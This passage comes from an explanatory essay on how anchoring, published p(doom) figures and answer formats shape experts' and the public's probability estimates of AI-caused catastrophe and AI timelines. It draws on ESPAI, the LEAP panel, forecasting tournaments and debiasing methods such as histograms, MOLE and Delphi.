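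Grace also replies that if comparison with other rare events really lowers estimates, people who think harder about AI risk should come across such events and lower theirs. In ESPAI, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those given by researchers who had thought less. But researchers chose how much to think about AI risk. Those who found it alarming probably thought about it more, and they will also have read more of other people's p(doom) figures, nearly all of them in percentages. So this comparison is weak evidence of how the same researchers would answer in odds.

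Grace adds that, as far as she knew, the drop in the public survey had been seen only once. Karger's follow-up with fewer examples again shows that people rely on the list, but it came from the same institute and included no experts, so it is not an independent replication.

The tournament's results are a better defence of percentages. Its AI experts gave a median of 0.02% for extinction caused by AI by 2030, and the public gave 0.001%, so answering in percentages evidently doesn't stop people from giving very small numbers when they think an event is very unlikely. But both groups also gave figures for 2050 and 2100, and they may have gone that low mainly to keep the 2030 figure well below the others. The experts' 3% for 2100 doesn't seem to be purely a product of the scale, but nobody can say how much of it is until someone asks experts for odds.

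### Published figures as anchors

People who follow AI have usually seen other people's p(doom) before giving their own. On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), the statement followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said current risks are low.

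Both articles preserved the number better than the rest of the claim. Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10%" to "10%". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then described the forecast as one for 2030, which shortens a decade to about four years. A reader of either article could remember the 10% but have only a vague idea of what it referred to.

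Shendruk's main criticism is that the figure is "a hunch with a percent sign", which people believe because of who said it. Some people who give such figures agree that they are guesses. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recently put the risk at 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Readers who move their own estimates towards Hubinger's 10% may be treating it as evidence, and whether that is a mistake depends on how much more Hubinger knows about the risk than they do.

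Several prominent people give similar estimates. Scribner lists about 20% for Elon Musk and 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which are close to Hinton's range and Hubinger's figure. The list also includes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99%. The similarity among the others is a little suspicious because Amodei's figure is for a catastrophic outcome, while Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within ten years. These people may have anchored on each other, but they may also have seen the same evidence or settled on round numbers that express serious worry without predicting disaster.

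Narayanan and Kapoor expect published figures to influence formal forecasts as well. Because nobody can collect a prize after human extinction, the institute's tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. In a future tournament with the same reward, the old medians, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a "powerful anchor", would be the obvious guess at other people's answers. Forecasters might start from them and adjust only slightly. This would be a sensible response to the rules, though, and forecasters could do it without changing their own beliefs. Testing the prediction would require a repeat of the tournament.

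The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares measured attendees' views before and after a public event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then presented counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey both times. The extinction question was taken from ESPAI, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

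The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their answer and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

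Kestin and Soares describe these changes as belief updates, partly because people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. But a before-and-after survey isn't enough to separate persuasion from anchoring. Between the two surveys, the audience heard arguments, watched a confident speaker and spent an hour on a book whose title predicts that everyone dies. Any of these could raise an estimate, as could social pressure, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge as a limitation. There was no comparison group that answered twice without attending, or that heard the arguments from someone who seemed unsure. The larger shift among newcomers is consistent with both explanations, since they had the most to learn from the arguments, but people who know less about a quantity also tend to anchor more.

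The same difficulty arises when estimates fall. During the institute's tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, towards the superforecasters' much lower figure. The experts may have heard good arguments or drifted towards the numbers around them. Karger added that news about AI during those months could also have caused the drop.

Neither ESPAI nor the institute's surveys nor the Harvard study randomly varied whether people saw a well-known person's p(doom). Researchers could easily do so by showing one group Hubinger's figure without any argument, another group the argument without a figure, and a third group neither, then asking everyone the same question. The Iowa physicians' estimates moved in response to a number that came with no author and no reasons. People would probably find a figure from a senior researcher at an AI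 company more informative, so it could well influence their estimates more.

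## Answer options as anchors, and methods to reduce anchoring

A survey's answer options can also act as anchors. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the odds experiment, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One of its first questions described three levels of AI progress, and critics soon argued that the descriptions might have influenced people's responses.

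### LEAP's three scenarios

All three scenarios describe the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from humans. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies in between. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

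The institute first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, November 2025) raised two objections to this and one to the scenarios themselves.

One objection was that the results omitted the phrase "best match". If AI in 2030 is slightly closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one, rapid is the best match, even if AI has not cured anything. The chance that the whole scenario comes true could therefore be much lower than the chance that it is the best match.

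Bouchard also pointed out that panellists had forecast votes rather than events. The blogger titotal explained the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it by mistake if progress is slower. The average expected vote is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, well above the panellist's own 23%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scored forecasts by squared error, which rewards giving the average, but a rule based on absolute error would reward answering 20%, the more likely of the two results.

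Few people would work this out during a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading the question, and others probably did too. So we can't tell how many answers were forecasts of votes and how many were ordinary probabilities.

The institute accepted both objections. By early December 2025 it had changed its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" as the closest match. It defended asking about votes by saying that it can count them in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario came true. titotal thought this was a fair reason to include the question, but suggested also asking panellists directly how likely they think each scenario is.

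### Did the slow scenario act as an anchor?

Bouchard's main complaint was that the slow scenario was too ambitious. Panellists could not choose a slower one, so those who expected little progress may have taken the slow scenario as a minimum and raised their expectations. This would be anchoring in a loose sense, since the starting point is a description rather than a number.

To show that the scenario was ambitious, Bouchard mentions in a comment on titotal's post that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. But the scenario could have influenced people's estimates whether or not it was realistic, because even an accurate anchor can pull estimates towards itself.

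A co-author of the LEAP report, speaking personally, replied that "best match" covers any slower outcome and that the panel could understand this. Some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Adding more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful, and other LEAP questions allow for very little progress. Another commenter, Benjamin Tereick, saw no sign of bias in the results.

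The results can't show whether the scenarios anchored the experts, though. The experts might have predicted 28% for "slow" whatever the scenarios said, or 50% if the scenario had not raised their expectations. As Bouchard argued, finding out requires at least two versions of the question.

Even then, comparing the votes for "slow" would not be enough. If a second version described "slow" as no progress at all, fewer people should choose it simply because it would cover fewer outcomes. A better test would randomly show people one set of scenarios or the other, then ask everyone the same concrete question, such as what year household robots will be able to load a dishwasher. If the group that saw the more ambitious scenarios gave earlier years, the scenarios must have influenced them. The LEAP author said the panel was already testing framing and that results would follow.

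### LEAP's dates for advanced AI

In 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to give a date when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

These dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, which makes them earlier for anyone who doubts that it will, even without anchoring on 2100. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance of it happening by 2100, their median under this assumption is the year when that chance reaches 30%, not 50%. LEAP's 2050 is also hard to compare with ESPAI's 2047, which has no such condition and includes physical work.

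### The pull towards an equal split

A list of options can affect probabilities even if none of the options is ambitious. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) showed that people's stated probabilities are biased towards an equal split across the listed options, an effect called partition dependence. The bias is towards 50% for each option when there are two and 20% when there are five.

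Fox and Clemen think this bias is a form of anchoring and adjustment, in which people start by giving every option the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know about each one. In their five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

A question's wording alone can change how many options it suggests. People asked for the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday" may think of seven days and start from one in seven. If asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day, they may think of yes and no and start from one in two. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several experiments of this kind with 603 people. Most of the effects on probabilities replicated but were weaker than in the original. An effect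 on people's choices between bets did not replicate consistently.

### ESPAI's five outcomes

ESPAI asked researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. An equal split would give each outcome 20%, so if researchers started from 20% and adjusted too little, the median of their real beliefs was lower than 5%.

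A simple model treats the answer as a weighted average of the equal split and the person's belief:

answer = w × 20% + (1 − w) × belief

Here w is the weight on the equal split. A weight of 0 means people report what they believe, and a weight of 1 means they ignore their beliefs and divide the probability equally. For an answer of 5%, a weight of 0.1 implies a belief of 3.3%, because 0.1 × 20% is 2% and 0.9 × 3.3% is the other 3%. A weight of 0.2 implies a belief of 1.25%. The weight can't exceed 0.25, because at 0.25 the equal split accounts for the whole 5% and the implied belief is zero.

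This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured w for ESPAI. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, used the same model in four other settings and found average weights of 0.26, 0.64, 0.45 and 0.13. The first three are too high for an answer of 5%, because they would imply a belief below 0%. The lowest, from a German survey about inflation, may be the most relevant because respondents there also thought the event was unlikely. At that weight, ESPAI's 5% would imply a belief of about 2.8%. However, Zihlmann warns that the model may fail for probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

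ESPAI's extinction questions, which list no outcomes, help to limit the possible size of the effect. If people treat such a question as a choice between yes and no, the equal split is 50%. The pull is then stronger, so the same belief should produce a higher answer:

| Weight on the equal split | Belief implied by 5% in the five-outcome question | Answer the same belief would give to a yes/no question |
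|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 1.25% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 12.5% |

The broad extinction question had a median of 5%, which is consistent with a weight of zero if researchers think extinction is as likely as an "extremely bad" outcome. They may think it less likely, because an outcome can be extremely bad without human extinction and because the five-outcome question is conditional on HLMI existing. But the weight in a yes/no answer of 5% can't be above 0.1, since 0.1 × 50% is already 5%. If the weight is the same in both questions, the median belief about extremely bad outcomes is at least 3.3%. Within this model, partition dependence could therefore explain at most about a third of the 5% median for extremely bad outcomes.

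The same pull toward 50% matters much less for probabilities near the middle of the scale. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If that answer gave the 50% anchor a weight of 0.2, the underlying belief would be 65%, only three percentage points higher.

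### Using more than one format

The simplest remedy is to ask in several formats and average the results, as ESPAI does with its two date formats. Averaging helps if the formats' errors point in opposite directions. If one format is accurate and the other is badly wrong, the average is worse than the accurate one, but averaging avoids the risk of using only the bad one.

Zihlmann uses the difference between formats to estimate the bias and remove it. In one experiment, people gave the chance that they had scored highest in a group of four. The average was 21.6% among those who gave a probability for each of the four ranks, and 37.7% among those who gave probabilities only for "first" and "not first". An equal split across the options would put 25% on first place with four options and 50% with two. The answers rose by 16.1 points while the equal split rose by 25, so the equal split had a weight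 of 16.1 ÷ 25, or 0.64, in people's answers. Removing its influence left an average belief of about 15.5%. People who had looked overconfident with two options turned out to be underconfident.

The corrected figures seem more accurate than the raw ones. In an experiment with 415 people betting on World Cup matches, the corrected figures were closer to the results by one measure of error and about as close by another. An AI survey could apply the same correction by giving half its respondents ESPAI's five outcomes and the other half only "extremely bad" and "anything else". The correction would be less reliable for p(doom) because the answers are so small. It wouldn't work for ESPAI's date formats, since nobody knows what number each format pulls people towards.

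People can also anchor on their own earlier answers. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) extended the model to include this and applied it to two sets of expert forecasts. The amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same screen. Some anchoring remained even with careful design, so Prava and colleagues recommend correcting for it afterwards. ESPAI would be a good survey to try this correction on, because respondents give three dates or three probabilities in a row and the first could influence the others.

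### Asking for a whole distribution

A forecaster can also spread probability over the range of possible answers instead of giving a single number. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring and subjective belief distributions*, tested this in two preregistered experiments with 1,467 participants and found that it weakened anchoring.

In the first experiment, described in detail in Holm and colleagues' 2024 working paper, Americans answered questions about the price of a hotel room in Rome. They first said whether the average was above or below an anchor, which was either $134 or $546. Some then gave a single estimate, and others drew a histogram of how they thought prices were distributed. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was $189 for single estimates but only $80 for histograms, and the anchoring index fell from 0.53 to 0.16.

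However, the histograms did not always make people more accurate. The true average was $279.50. Drawing a histogram moved the high-anchor group's average estimate closer to the truth, from $481 to $418, but moved the low-anchor group's further away, from $292 to $339. Both groups moved towards $400, which is the middle of the histogram's range and the average that an equal split across its price bands would give. Partition dependence may therefore explain some of the improvement, in which case the histogram partly replaced one anchor with another.

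Splitting probability equally across answer bands would be a serious problem for AI timelines, because the survey's designers have to choose the bands. If eight of ten bands end before 2060, an equal split puts 80% of the probability before 2060. ESPAI avoids bands by collecting three points on each person's distribution, but it still shows people either years or probabilities. It did not randomly assign anchors, so its data can't be used to test whether asking for three points makes timelines less prone to anchoring than asking for one.

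### Choosing between random numbers

Another approach is to show people so many numbers that no single one can act as the anchor. In More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE), a computer repeatedly shows two random values from a set range, and the person says which is closer to the truth and how confident they are. If they are certain, the program removes all values beyond the rejected one from the range. After ten rounds, it averages the estimates implied by each choice.

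Clausen and Welsh (2018), in *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, tested the method with 62 people who predicted the scores of Australian football teams. Everyone first compared the score with an anchor between 20 and 300. Estimates that people stated directly had a correlation of 0.27 with the anchors. MOLE estimates showed almost no anchoring, with a correlation of 0.02, but they were less accurate, with an average error of 46 points compared with 40 for direct estimates.

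The method would need a different scale for p(doom). If the values were drawn from 0% to 100%, someone who thinks the chance of extinction is practically zero would always choose the lower value with certainty. The lower of two random values is 33% on average in the first round, and the range then shrinks by about a third each round. Averaged over ten rounds, the program's estimate would be about 10%. Drawing the values as odds, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100 million, would make small probabilities reasonably likely to appear, but the designers would still have to decide where the range ends.

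### Estimating alone, then arguing against the estimate

To stop people from anchoring on each other, organisers can collect estimates before anyone sees the group's answers. In the Delphi method, experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Metaculus similarly hides the crowd's forecast on a new question for a while. The institute's 2022 tournament also began with individual forecasts, so we know that the AI experts' median estimate for extinction later fell.

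Collecting private estimates before a discussion records what people initially thought, but it doesn't show whether their later changes were improvements. It also can't undo anchoring on figures they had already seen, such as a famous person's p(doom). An experiment could measure how much the crowd's forecast influences people by showing it to only some of them, chosen at random.

Forecasters can also argue against the first number that comes to mind. If anchoring works by making people think of facts that fit the anchor, thinking of facts that don't fit should weaken it. Clausen and Welsh cite experiments from 1992 and 2000 in which considering contrary information did reduce anchoring. Someone whose first thought is 10% could write down why the true figure might be 1% and why it might be 40%. Doing both is important because a survey that asked only for reasons to go lower would push everyone's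 estimates down.

LEAP asks panellists to explain their forecasts, but explaining a forecast is different from arguing against it, and may even make people more attached to it. A survey could easily test whether arguing against a forecast reduces anchoring by asking a random half of its respondents for a reason their first answer might be wrong, then letting everyone revise.

### Giving examples of known risks

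Reference examples are meant to help people who have little sense of the difference between 1% and one in a million, but they are also the remedy most likely to create new anchors. In the follow-up to the institute's odds experiment, for example, several people chose the lowest number on the list.

Researchers could test whether the examples act as anchors by randomly varying the rarest one while keeping the question and answer format the same. If the median answer moves with the rarest example, people are using the examples as anchors. If it barely moves, the examples are probably helping people express something they already believe. Researchers could also move the examples to an earlier exercise, in which people estimate risks with known frequencies and then learn the correct answers. This would give people practice with small probabilities without placing a list of examples beside the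 AI question.
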